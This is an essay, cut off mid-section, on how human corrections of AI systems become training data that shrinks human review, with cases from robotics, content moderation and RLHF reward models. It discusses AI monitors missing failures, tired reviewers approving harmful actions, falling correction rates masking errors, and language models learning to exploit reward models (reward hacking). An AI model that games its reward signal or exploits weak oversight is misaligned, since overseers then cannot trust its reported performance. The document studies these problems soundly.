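# When human corrections become training data that replaces the human reviewer

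## What a human correction does, and how it becomes training data

Organisations that use an AI system often pay people to check it. A reviewer is anyone whose job is to check and correct the system. A correction is any human act that changes or rejects what the system did: a takeover, an override, a denial, a rewrite or a lower rating. Corrections leave records, and developers use those records to train or tune the system, or to build an automatic reviewer, so that people have less to correct. This can make the system better and its supervision cheaper, but it also gradually removes the human checking that produced the records.

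*AI Appeals Processor* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) describes a classifier for letters that citizens send to a government agency. Russian law sorts these letters into complaints, applications and proposals. The classifier suggests a type and a destination for each letter, and an operator confirms or corrects both before the letter is sent on. Suppose someone writes that the lift in their building is broken and asks for a repair. The classifier suggests "complaint", but the operator decides that the letter is an application and changes the label. The software logs every field before and after the operator's review, and the developers periodically add the corrected labels to the training data. If the retraining works, the next version will label such letters as applications, and the operator will no longer need to correct them.

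The operators who correct the classifier can be wrong too. Working alone on 1,500 test letters, they had chosen the right type 67% of the time, while the classifier that the agency deployed was right 78% of the time. Both were scored against a golden set, a small set of cases that experts have labelled and that serves as the standard for a model or for other reviewers. A correction is still only one person's judgment, though operators may well do better when they review a suggestion than when they label a letter from scratch.

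### Four functions of a correction

When the operator changes the label on the lift letter, the most obvious effect is that this letter goes to the right office. That effect does not extend to other letters. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) distinguishes such an intervention from a lasting reconfiguration of the system, using the example of an office coffee machine with a knob that adds water to one cup without changing the next person's coffee.

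The correction also supplies a training example. Beskorovainyi notes that without a record of the output before and after review, nobody could tell corrections from routine confirmations. The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) also records whether the reviewer kept the system's intent. Adding a missing detail to an insurance letter without changing the coverage decision counts as a refinement, and reversing the decision counts as a replacement. Many refinements around one policy clause may point to a poor template or weak document search, while many replacements suggest that the policy is ambiguous or that the system lacks context.

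*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models how experts' work becomes training data. In the model, the knowledge available to machines grows through research and also by an amount βT, where T is the time experts spend steering and checking, and β is the rate at which software captures what they do. Experts cannot do this work without producing data that helps automate it, which the paper calls the "codifier's curse." An individual expert gains little by refusing, since a competitor can supply much the same data. The model is theoretical, and the paper does not measure β.

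Corrections are also evidence of how well a system performs. The correction rate is the share of cases, or of running time, in which a person corrects the system; roboticists, who count takeovers, call it the intervention rate. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) defines it as ρ(W) = Σc(x)/|W|, where W is a run of consecutive outputs and c(x) is 1 if output x needed a human correction and 0 if it did not. In the paper's framework, an agent earns more autonomy on a skill when ρ is lower than it was three windows earlier and below a fixed ceiling, the score from an automatic quality scorer (if there is one) supports the change, and a person approves it.

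Finally, correcting keeps the reviewer in practice. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models skill at checking as a stock that decays unless practice or training renews it. Its numerical illustration compares two organisations, one with a highly informative automatic checker and one with a weaker checker. While the checkers work, the first organisation detects 99.3% of errors and the second detects 86.8%. But the first stops paying for routine practice, so when its checker first fails, its staff detect 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0% at the second. These figures depend on the parameters chosen, but it is plausible that better automation makes spare human skill look like a waste of money.

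Training on corrections can remove the need for a person to stop an error, by teaching the system not to make it. It does not replace the evidence and practice that come from correcting, and both shrink as corrections become rare. *Humanwashing* (2026) makes the related point that learning from human feedback is a real loop, but its designers did not build it to provide oversight.

### The retraining loop

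A person reviews a model's output and corrects it, the developer logs the correction and retrains the model on it, and fewer cases then go to people. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes most of this loop at Airbnb. A language model drafts two replies to a customer's message. The support worker marks which is better and by how much, says whether they will use it and why, rates the help articles the model drew on, and flags any that are missing. Preference data are records of which of two or more outputs a person judged better. Airbnb tuned its reply-writing model directly on these records. Other developers first use preference data to train a reward model, which learns to score new outputs as the raters would, and then tune the system to score well.

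The company then retrains the models that find articles and write replies, tests them on curated cases and redeploys them. In the pilot, 40 support workers annotated more than 5,000 cases, the update cycle shrank from three months to weeks, and workers' adoption of the suggested replies rose by 4.5%. An AI judge (a model that rates, approves or blocks outputs or actions in place of a person) screened the annotations and removed 34.5% of the examples meant for the reply-writing model. This filter improved document search and citations, so it probably removed a lot of noise, but it also meant that a model was already selecting which human judgments were used for training.

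Corrections can take effect before any retraining. In Weber and Taneja's design, the software first retrieves recent corrections to guide the next outputs, which takes hours and doesn't change the model. It exports the corrections for a model update only when enough have accumulated.

Retraining can also be quick. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, turns users' interactions into reward signals and can produce a new version of its model every five hours. The people making the corrections may not think of themselves as reviewers. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) announced that from 24 April the company would train its models on interaction data from individual users of Copilot, its coding assistant, unless they opted out. Windows Central's *Microsoft's GitHub is going to start using Copilot interactions to train AI* (2026) quotes a list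 of this data that includes outputs the user accepted or modified, so a programmer who rewrites half a suggestion to fix the code is also labelling data.

Pinterest has measured the last step, in which fewer cases reach people. *PinSieve* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model, trained on reviewers' verdicts, that scores posts simpler filters could not settle. Posts that score below a threshold pass automatically, and the rest go to a person. Compared with the module it replaced, the model raised the share passing automatically from 20.48% to 41.99%, with a slightly lower estimated miss rate. Handing a case, or the final decision on it, to a person is called deferral, and here the threshold controls how often it happens. Developers can also use active learning, which means sending a human labeller the cases whose labels would improve the model most.

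Whichever rule they use, they collect many human verdicts on some kinds of cases and few on others. Pinterest's reviewers see escalated posts by default but only a sample of those that passed. Gao and colleagues warn that simply retraining on the verdicts that come back could amplify the model's blind spots. This bias is known as selective labels, because human verdicts exist only for the cases the system sent to a person.

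### Training the system or training its checker

Developers can use the same log of corrections to train the system that made the errors, so that it makes fewer and the reviewer has less to find. They can also use it to train a second model to do the reviewing. This second use is distillation in the broad sense, which means training or tuning a model to reproduce decisions that someone or something else made. The second model replaces the human reviewer, but the system it reviews may make as many errors as before.

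The logistics company SF Express built an automatic reviewer for disputes over liability for damaged parcels. Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Trace2Policy*, recorded two expert auditors as they decided such disputes and had a language model turn the recordings into written rules. They then refined the rules by comparing their results with the auditors' decisions. The finished reviewer is ordinary program code. Human auditors still review every case, and the developers revise the rules when five or more errors with the same root cause accumulate.

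On 1,462 cases set aside before the deployment period, the program matched the auditors' decisions 77.3% of the time. Approving every case would have matched them 76.6% of the time. The program found only 29% of the cases that the auditors rejected, and finding those cases is the purpose of an audit. Zha and colleagues suggest that high-confidence cases could gradually skip human review, but they did not measure that step, and their data give reason not to pick the cases by the program's stated confidence. On a separate set of 139 cases, the program reported high confidence for 70% of its correct decisions and 64% of its incorrect ones.

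### A worked example with 10,000 cases

In an invented example, a system handles 10,000 cases per round and gets 800 wrong. Reviewers look at every case, catch 600 of the errors and miss 200. Each retraining halves the number of errors they can catch but does not change the number they miss.

| Retrainings so far | Errors caught | Errors missed | Error rate | Correction rate | Share of errors caught |
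|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 200 | 8% | 6% | 75% |
| 1 | 300 | 200 | 5% | 3% | 60% |
| 2 | 150 | 200 | 3.5% | 1.5% | 43% |
| 3 | 75 | 200 | 2.75% | 0.75% | 27% |

After n retrainings, the reviewers make 600/2ⁿ corrections and catch 3/(3 + 2ⁿ) of the errors. This share falls from 75% to 27% after three retrainings, even though the reviewers are as good at the job as before, because retraining removes only errors that they were good at finding.

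While people still check everything, the column of missed errors stays at 200 in every round. Three retrainings have therefore saved the reviewers a lot of work without reducing the number of errors that reach whoever receives the output. If the organisation now drops the review, that number rises to 275. This may be reasonable, since reviewers read about 17 cases for each error they stopped at the start and 133 by the end. But a manager who mistakes the correction rate for the error rate will expect only 75 errors. The true error rate was a third higher than the correction rate at the start, and after three rounds it is nearly four times as high.

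Retraining could reduce the number of missed errors below the assumed 200. Some will share a cause with the caught errors and disappear along with them, and reviewers with less to fix might look harder. The number could also rise, because a missed error goes into the log as a confirmation, and at the agency that Beskorovainyi describes, confirmations become labelled examples just as corrections do. In the invented case, the log behind the third retraining would hold 1,050 corrections and 600 errors marked as correct.

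An automatic reviewer does not solve this problem. A perfect copy of these reviewers would catch the same 600 errors at the start and miss the same 200. If it checked the system's output after the third retraining, it would catch 75 of 275 errors. The two models would have correlated errors, meaning they would tend to make mistakes on the same cases, because both learned from people who could not see that those cases were wrong.

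### Reading a falling correction rate

Now take three organisations, also invented, that all see corrections fall from 600 to 75 per 10,000 cases.

| What changed | Errors made | Errors corrected | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system makes fewer errors of every kind | 100 | 75 | 25 |
| The reviewers stop looking carefully | 800 | 75 | 725 |
| Retraining removes only errors that reviewers can see | 275 | 75 | 200 |

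The correction count is the same in all three, and the number of errors that get through varies by a factor of 29.

Weber and Taneja acknowledge a problem with their own promotion rule, since a low correction rate can mean either that the system is competent or that the reviewer no longer checks carefully. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a safeguard that sends its reviewer five hundred actions a day can be less safe than one that sends five, because a reviewer who has seen a long run of harmless requests approves a harmful one by habit. Training can then make the problem worse by lowering the correction rate further. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out that if developers treat a tired reviewer's approvals as signs of success, they may end up training the system to produce confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim.

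Errors that the reviewer cannot see are harder to document. After several retraining cycles at the government agency, operators checked a sample of the classifier's live decisions and judged more than 95% correct. Beskorovainyi cautions that this figure is not comparable with the 78% test score because the letters were different, the model had since learned from operator-verified labels, and the operators could see the label they were judging. A model trained on operators' labels will come to reproduce their judgments, including the mistaken ones.

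A system can also get fewer rejections by attempting less. A retrained version of Cursor's code-completion model makes 21% fewer suggestions, and users accept them at a 28% higher rate. If that 28% is a relative increase, users accept about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the whole drop is in rejected suggestions. This helps people writing code, but it does not show that the model can complete anything it could not before.

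Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them, and Weber and Taneja recommend similar periodic checks. A reviewer who still finds three in four planted errors has not stopped looking, which would rule out the second organisation in the table. This result would not distinguish the first from the third, because whoever plants the errors will choose kinds that people already know how to recognise. Distinguishing those two requires information from outside the loop, such as how the cases eventually turned out, or held-out human judgments, which are kept out of training and tuning so that they can still test the system. Those judgments help only if the people who make them can see what the reviewers could not.

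## Robots that learn from human takeovers

In robotics a correction is easy to see, because a person takes the controls. Roboticists call the program that chooses a robot's movements a policy. The simplest way to train one is behavioural cloning, in which engineers record an expert doing the task and then fit the policy to reproduce the expert's action in each recorded situation. The recordings cover only situations the expert gets into. A good driver hardly ever ends up with two wheels on the verge, so the data contain few examples of how to steer back from there. A small steering error can therefore put the policy in a situation where it has little to imitate and is more likely to make another error.

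*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows how much errors can compound. Suppose the policy errs with probability ε in the situations an expert meets, and the task lasts T steps. If one error never led to another, the policy would make about Tε errors. But an error at any step can lead to errors in up to T further steps, so the expected number of errors can reach T²ε. For a policy that errs once in 1,000 steps on a 500-step task, the expected number of errors is about 0.5 if errors don't compound and up to 250 if they do.

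### DAgger

Ross and colleagues' algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects the expert's answers in the situations that the learner gets itself into.

1. Record the expert doing the task and train a first policy on the recordings.
2. Run the policy and log every state it reaches, including the bad ones.
3. Have the expert label each of those states with the action they would have taken.
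4. Add the labelled states to all the data collected so far.
5. Train a new policy on the whole set and go back to step 2.
6. After the last round, keep whichever policy does best on validation data.

In early rounds, the expert can also choose some of the robot's actions, so that a poor first policy doesn't keep the robot in states that a better policy would never reach.

After enough rounds, at least one of the policies has a total cost at most uTε above the expert's, plus a constant. Here ε is the error rate the best available policy could achieve on the states visited in training, and u is the most a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and errors grow in proportion to T. But u can be as large as T when the first mistake puts the car in a ditch, and the guarantee is then no better than for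 behavioural cloning. The bound also measures policies against the expert, so the expert's bad habits count as correct.

### Letting the person decide when to take over

Step 3 is awkward for people, who must show how they would steer while something else is steering. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) points out that drivers depend on feeling the car respond and probably give worse labels without that feedback. In HG-DAgger, the person watches the policy drive, takes over when the car seems unsafe, steers it back to safety and returns control. Only the person's actions during the recovery become labels.

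Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a car that had to weave between stationary cars. They started with 10,000 labelled actions and planned five further rounds of 2,000. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger or behavioural cloning. By the last round the policy mostly avoided unsafe situations, so there were fewer human corrections to learn from and the round produced fewer labels than planned.

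Kelly and colleagues also used the timing of the takeovers as data. The policy was a group of neural networks, and the researchers measured its doubt by how much the networks disagreed. They logged the doubt at each takeover and averaged the last quarter of the entries to get a threshold for danger. They proposed that a later system could use this threshold to decide when the policy should stop driving and a more cautious program should take over. They warn that their method does not suit tasks where people cannot spot danger and react quickly.

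Later methods use takeovers differently. Sirius reweights the training data, treating takeovers as evidence of where a person trusts the robot and where they don't. RLIF and HIL-SERL use reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trial and error from a reward, typically 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. The table shows how these methods would treat an invented episode in which the robot acts for 40 steps and a person then takes over for 20, based on the descriptions in *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026).

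| Method | What the episode adds to training |
|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | The person's 20 actions become examples to copy, and the robot's 40 steps add nothing |
| Sirius | Both sets of actions become examples, and the person's count for more |
| RLIF | The robot gets a negative reward at the point where the person took over |
| HIL-SERL | All 60 steps enter a buffer of past experience, and the person's 20 also enter a buffer of demonstrations |

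HG-DAgger relies on the person steering well, while RLIF relies on the person taking over at the right moments. RLIF's policy learns to avoid whatever makes people take over, which is the same as avoiding failure only if their timing is right. HIL-SERL draws training batches from both its demonstration buffer and its reinforcement learning buffer, and uses the task reward to help determine whether the person's actions were worth adopting.

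### How far the human work falls

HG-DAgger and Sirius require someone to watch the robot all the time, even if they seldom touch the controls. *ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) automates the watching. Its detector compares the robot's run so far with every recorded demonstration. If the run differs too much from the closest one, the software puts a request in a queue and a free operator takes over. This lets a few operators look after several robots.

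The researchers compared ARMADA with Sirius on four real tasks: pouring marbles into a bowl, hanging up a mug, putting a mango in a drawer and folding a towel. Each policy began with 50 demonstrations and ran for three rounds, with retraining after the first and second. The human intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points with ARMADA and by 8.8 with Sirius, and ARMADA's success rate rose more than four times as much as Sirius's. But ARMADA needed more human help than Sirius in the first round, so its intervention rate had more room to fall. After a failure, the robot moves back to an earlier position while a person restores the scene, for example by gathering up spilled marbles. An ablation suggests that this extra work at the start accounts for much of the later improvement.

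The detector was nearly 95% accurate on average across the four tasks, but in a separate comparison on the mug task it flagged only 78% of failures. A failure that triggers no alarm brings no correction and does not raise the intervention rate, so if nobody is watching, it could look like good performance. Even after retraining, the robot sometimes misjudged how a mug was turned or how deeply it had gripped a cup. Yu and colleagues think that correcting the robot's movements cannot fully fix such errors of perception.

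The human effort required also depends on which situations the robot practises. In *Mulligan*, Ankile, Dong and colleagues (2026) examined a policy with 86% success and found that 95% of its failures came from a quarter of the starting positions. An operator who spreads practice evenly across starting positions therefore mostly watches the robot succeed. Mulligan starts part of each round from positions where the robot has just failed, and the rest from positions far from any already tried. If a correction would show only how to recover from a blunder, such as dropping a pen, the operator also demonstrates the whole task from the same starting position.

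Ankile and colleagues compared this with HG-DAgger on three real tasks. Both methods had the same number of supervised episodes, and the operators did not know which policy they were testing. The full method, which also uses a learned value estimate to choose among possible actions, ended with a higher success rate than HG-DAgger at inserting a pen (76% against 42%), placing a nut on a peg (72% against 62%), and seating a rope in two clips (34% against 18%). With 50 tests per policy, only the pen difference is clear on its own, but pooled over all rounds, the targeted practice helped on every task.

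On the rope task, the share of steps under human control fell from 43.6% in the first round to 35.1% in the fifth with evenly spread practice, and from 44.2% to 39.3% with Mulligan. These figures exclude the extra full demonstrations. Mulligan produced the better policy but ended with more human control, probably because it kept sending the robot to difficult positions.

The intervention rate is also a poor measure of what the robot can finish alone. In the fifth round of evenly spread practice, the robot controlled about two-thirds of the steps, and human and robot together completed all 100 episodes, but success depended on the steps that people controlled. The policy trained on all the data up to that point then completed only 9 of 50 tests by itself.

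### Software that intervenes in place of a person

An operator notices trouble, takes over, corrects the robot and hands back control. ARMADA automates the first step, and *AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) automates the last as well. Its monitor compares the camera images and the policy's planned movements with those from successful runs, and calls the operator after two poor matches in a row. While the operator steers, the policy keeps planning in the background, and it regains control once its plans match the successful runs again.

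After two rounds of this on seven two-armed tasks, the policies averaged 80.0% success, compared with 68.6% when operators chose both moments themselves. Operators also spent less time in control, averaging 122.9 seconds per task instead of 179.9. Tang and Zhi suggest that operators keep control for too long and so record stretches the policy can already handle. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

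In UniIntervene++ software does the correcting too. Lin and colleagues started from HIL-SERL and added an agent that repeatedly chooses which of three controllers should run the robot:

- the policy that is being trained;
- trajectory correction, which steers the robot's hand towards a point on a successful demonstration;
- CodePolicy, a program that plans reaching, gripping and holding from the estimated positions of objects.

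The chosen controller runs until it finishes, reaches a time limit or hits a safety stop, and the agent then chooses again. The agent's reward is the task reward minus a penalty for each call to one of the two helpers and a penalty for running any controller for long, so it learns when to intervene, which helper to use and when to give control back. The helpers' actions go into the demonstration buffer, where HIL-SERL stores human corrections. The reviewing program at SF Express reproduces a person's decisions, but this agent learns from whether the task succeeds, so it need not inherit an operator's sense of when to step in.

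The experiments used a single robot arm and five tasks: transferring a ring, inserting a tube, inserting a USB plug, wiping a whiteboard and folding a towel. On average, people controlled 0.77% of training steps, compared with 54.03% under HIL-SERL. Two earlier systems that automate interventions needed human control for 14.29% and 18.84% of steps. After training, the policies succeeded in 269 of 300 tests (89.67%), compared with 251 of 300 (83.67%) for HIL-SERL.

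People or software intervened in 56.04% of UniIntervene++'s training steps, slightly more than people alone did under HIL-SERL, but software now did nearly all of this work. The policy needed less help as training went on. On the ring task, its share of control rose from 35.78% to 90.51%, and its success rate without help rose from zero to 88.33%.

CodePolicy contributed the most. The trained policies for the ring and the towel never succeeded without it, but they still succeeded 50% and 47% of the time without trajectory correction. CodePolicy and the demonstrations supplied most of the task knowledge that an operator would otherwise have provided during training.

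**Unassisted windows.** An agent with reliable helpers might keep using them after the policy has learned to manage alone, and would then lack recent evidence of what the policy can do. The system therefore regularly sets aside a window in which the policy must act without help. The policy passes if it completes the task, or if it moves far enough along the path of a demonstration without straying too far from it. Several passes in a row lengthen the next windows, while straying or a safety stop shortens them. The agent also trains on data from these windows, so it keeps learning what the policy achieves unassisted.

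These windows deliberately collect evidence that would otherwise come from watching how often a person had to step in. A pass means only that the policy kept up with a demonstration for a short stretch, and a policy that found its own good route might fail. Lin and colleagues measure task success in separate tests. Every version of the agent they tested included the windows, so their results do not show how much the windows help.

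The agent cannot call a person, but a person can take control at any moment with a hand controller. Doing so also ends an unassisted window. People took over mostly early in training, when the policy was still moving the robot into unsafe positions. These emergency takeovers also enter the demonstration buffer and become training data. The 0.77% figure includes only steps under human control, not time spent watching. An override protects the robot only if someone is ready to use it, so the saving in staff time may be much smaller than the fall from 54.03% suggests.

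### How good the human corrections are

How much is lost by replacing human corrections with automatic ones depends on how good the human ones are, and *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) found that many were, by its estimate, no better than the robot's own actions. Eight people with experience of controlling robots remotely each supervised a simulated arm on three tasks while it learned by the HIL-SERL method, which gave 24 runs and about 40,000 steps under human control. A separately trained value function estimated how quickly the task could be finished after each action. By this measure, the person's action was better than the robot's in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the participant. In 30.1% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from completing the task than when the person stepped in.

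The value function is a trained model and may score the participants unfairly. If someone begins to grasp an object from the left when the reference policy would go from the right, the value function can treat the first few movements as lost time even if the plan would work. The participants also steered through a simplified interface with two camera views, and might have done better with a real arm in front of them.

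More complicated robots seem to make the problem worse. *ROVE* (2026) describes takeovers of a humanoid robot with dexterous hands, in which even skilled operators hesitated or pulled the hands back while adjusting to the robot's pose. When the researchers trained a policy on these takeovers with HG-DAgger, it did worse on both of their tasks than a policy trained on demonstrations alone.

The timing of takeovers was more informative than the steering. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people took over when the robot had stopped making progress, and seldom after a single bad action. A rule based on stalled progress identified 61% of the takeover moments in data set aside for testing, compared with 45% for a rule based on bad actions, but both rules also flagged many moments when nobody took over.

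Q-OIL therefore treats a correction as a hint about what to try. Corrected steps earn a bonus, which encourages the robot to explore similar actions. A second value estimate leaves out the bonus so that the robot does not learn to value the failure that led to the takeover. In tests with a two-armed robot, Q-OIL succeeded 50% of the time at packing a bottle into a bag and 70% at pouring coffee beans. A method that combined reinforcement learning with copying the corrections succeeded 0% and 30% of the time, and needed more human control during training.

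These results weaken one objection to UniIntervene++, because the human corrections it does without were probably far from perfect. But they don't show that people are unnecessary as judges, since participants could often tell that the robot was stuck even when they steered it badly. Robotics also has an advantage over many other uses of AI, because whether the ring is on the peg can be checked directly and used to correct both the person's judgment and the software's.

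### Low intervention rates and unfamiliar conditions

An intervention rate is an average over the conditions that came up. If condition k makes up a share pₖ of episodes and the robot needs help in a share rₖ of those, the overall rate is Σpₖrₖ. A condition that never came up has pₖ = 0, so it cannot affect the rate. Suppose glare from a low sun occurs in one episode in 1,000, and the robot always needs help when it does. That adds only 0.1 percentage points to the rate, which nobody will notice. If the owner then moves the robot to a room where half the episodes have glare, it will need help in at least half of all episodes, even though the old rate was accurate for the old room.

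Real changes can be just as damaging and harder to spot. Ankile and colleagues cite a policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts, then in none of 8 from the same starting positions after an unrelated change to the laboratory. A method's results can also depend heavily on how much its task varies. In their simulations, HIL-SERL reached 94% success at putting a square nut on a fixed peg when the nut's position varied little. When the nut could start anywhere in a much larger area and the peg moved too, its success rate ended at 2%, even with human interventions during training.

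UniIntervene++'s human intervention rate of 0.77% is good evidence that people seldom had to take control in those five training set-ups while the software helpers were running. It doesn't show that the policy could have managed alone during training, when it had help in more than half of all steps. The separate tests show what the finished policies can do on those five tasks, but the intervention rate and the test results may not hold in a different room or with different objects.

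To find out whether a robot still needs human takeovers, researchers have to test it without help, under deliberately changed conditions. Ankile and colleagues keep testing separate from training and use starting positions that no policy has trained on. They do not count takeovers as failures, because operators sometimes step in when the robot would have succeeded. Yu and colleagues tested their towel-folding policy in a scene absent from its training and found that it improved steadily as the robots practised in three other scenes.

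Researchers can also test whether the software would call for help. Tang and Zhi moved a box by five centimetres just before the robot opened its lid. Their monitor called the operator in all ten of these runs and in none of the ten runs where the box was left alone. Two earlier monitors raised false alarms in at least eight of the ten undisturbed runs. This test is better evidence of how the software handles unfamiliar conditions than a low intervention rate, but it covers only one task and one kind of change, which the researchers had anticipated.

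## From human ratings to reward models and AI judges

No test of whether a chatbot has given good advice is as simple as using a camera to check whether a robot has put a ring on a peg. Developers of language models therefore pay people to compare answers, and the lower rating given to one answer is the correction. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model on these judgments. The reward model then supplies the reward and can keep scoring new outputs long after the raters have finished.

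### How a reward model learns from comparisons

In 2022 OpenAI used RLHF to make InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 model that follows instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how about 40 contractors wrote example answers, then ranked between four and nine outputs for each of 33,207 training prompts. Ranking four outputs gives 6 pairwise comparisons and ranking nine gives 36, so the rankings contained roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons. The reinforcement learning stage used 31,144 prompts, which the contractors did not label.

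The reward model takes a prompt x and an output y and returns a number, r(x, y). Its training relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns a difference between two scores into a probability. If y₁ and y₂ are two outputs for the same prompt, the probability that a person prefers y₁ is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The loss for each pair is −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), and training adjusts the model to minimize the average loss.

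Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 1.5 and answer B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, so the model predicts that a person will prefer A with probability σ(1) = 0.73. If the rater does prefer A, the loss is 0.31 and training pushes the two scores slightly further apart. If the rater prefers B, the loss is 1.31 and training pushes the scores closer together, about 2.7 times as hard. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change it. A rater who picks the better of two bad answers therefore gives the model no sign that both are bad.

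Raters often disagree, which limits how well any model can predict their choices. OpenAI's contractors agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues split the contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of contractors in those four groups 72.4% of the time, and of those in the fifth group 69.6%. On ordinary outputs, then, the reward models predicted a new rater's choice nearly as well as another rater would have.

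During reinforcement learning, the language model's reward is the reward model's score minus a penalty, β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)), where π is the model in training and π₀ is the model it started from. The penalty grows as π gives an answer a higher probability than π₀ did. OpenAI added it because a model that moves too far from its starting point may produce answers that the reward model scores too highly.

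The reward model replaced human raters during training, but OpenAI still had people evaluate the trained models. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and contractors who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences.

### Training with fewer human ratings

Later methods use models to produce the comparisons too. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in December 2022, people write a list of principles. A language model criticises and rewrites its own answers using the principles, and the developers train it on the rewritten versions. A model then chooses which of two answers better fits a principle, and these choices train the reward model. Anthropic called this last part reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. In the original version, model judgments replaced human ones for harmlessness, but people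 still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness.

In a 2023 comparison by Google researchers, people liked summaries from models trained by RLAIF about as much as summaries from models trained on human preferences. Anthropic said in January 2026 that Claude uses the company's current constitution to produce training data, including rankings of possible answers. Principles are much easier to revise than a million ratings. But a model decides what each principle means in a particular case, and nobody will notice a misinterpretation unless a person checks some of the cases.

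In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) kept people for that kind of checking. They gathered 40 million comparisons from public datasets and had annotators verify a small "gold" set. The annotators could use search engines and language models but had to make the final judgment themselves. Language models then labelled a larger "silver" set, using similar gold comparisons as examples.

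The researchers then trained a reward model on the silver labels and tested it on the gold ones. For each gold comparison it got wrong, they fetched eight similar comparisons for the language models to label next. For each one it got right, they fetched fewer as its confidence rose, and only one if it had given the correct answer a probability of 0.9. Eight rounds produced about a million comparisons. Language models labelled and filtered the remaining tens of millions without people.

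The final reward models trained on 26 million comparisons. One with 1.7 billion parameters averaged 75.2 across seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for a leading earlier model with 70 billion. Careful human labelling can evidently improve reward models a great deal, but this design also makes each gold label very influential. A mistaken label serves as an example for the labelling models, as a test answer for the reward model and as a guide to what to label next. Liu and colleagues kept another human-labelled set for sanity checks, but the process did not depend on its scores.

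By 2026 many researchers were using rubrics, lists of criteria that an answer should meet. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which each prompt has its own rubric and each criterion has a weight. An AI judge marks every criterion as met or not met. The reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all the criteria. Some criteria describe faults, and an answer meets those by avoiding the fault.

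Rubrics let experts contribute criteria without rating outputs, and experts may not even need to write the criteria themselves. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes software that learned rubrics for scientific writing from examples of expert work. Under the learned rubrics, high-quality human papers scored 1.39 points above GPT-5.6's writing, but low-quality human papers scored only 0.37 points above it. This is some evidence that the rubrics measured quality and not just whether the prose was human. However, the results depended heavily on which AI judge applied the rubrics, so good examples from experts were not enough.

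### Ratings of older models' outputs

A 2024 comparison of two answers may still be correct, but newer models give different answers and make different mistakes. Even InstructGPT's reward model had a mild form of this problem, because most of its comparisons involved outputs from before the reinforcement learning stage.

*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters. The researchers sorted language models into a weaker group, which solved 17–26% of olympiad-style mathematics problems on a single attempt, and a stronger and generally newer group, which solved 42–50%. An AI judge was given a problem with two answers from the same model, one right and one wrong, and had to pick the right one. The researchers trained nine judges on the weaker group's answers, one for each combination of three base models and three training methods.

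All nine judges were less accurate on the stronger group's answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Training judges on the stronger group's answers improved their accuracy on them by 0.3 to 7.6 points, but a large loss did not always come with a large gain. One judge built on Llama 3.1 lost 4.1 points and gained only 0.3, probably because those answers were just harder to mark. Another judge, built on the same model with a different training method, lost 5.5 points and gained 7.0 from newer data, so its old training data does seem to have been the problem.

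Updating the judges is fairly easy, at least in this setting. When Singh and colleagues continued training three of the old judges on newer answers, two came within a point of judges trained only on the newer answers, and the third remained 3.3 points behind. New questions were harder for the judges. In 17 of 18 comparisons on the mathematics problems, judges did worse on questions they had never seen than on new answers to familiar questions, by up to 10.2 points.

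The labels in this study came from an answer key, so they stayed correct as the answers improved. New human ratings are harder to get, because raters must still be able to tell which of two answers is right as the answers get better. An organisation that has let most of its raters go will also have fewer people to provide new ratings.

### Optimising too hard against a reward model

Even a recent reward model makes errors, and a language model trained against it tends to learn to exploit them. The reward model's score then keeps rising while the true quality of the outputs levels off or falls, which researchers call over-optimisation or reward hacking.

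Measuring the effect with people would take an enormous number of ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they used most of these to train smaller reward models, called proxies. They then optimised against the proxies using reinforcement learning and best-of-n, which means generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score.

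They measured how far a model had moved from its starting point by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The true gain R closely followed these formulas:

- R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n
- R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

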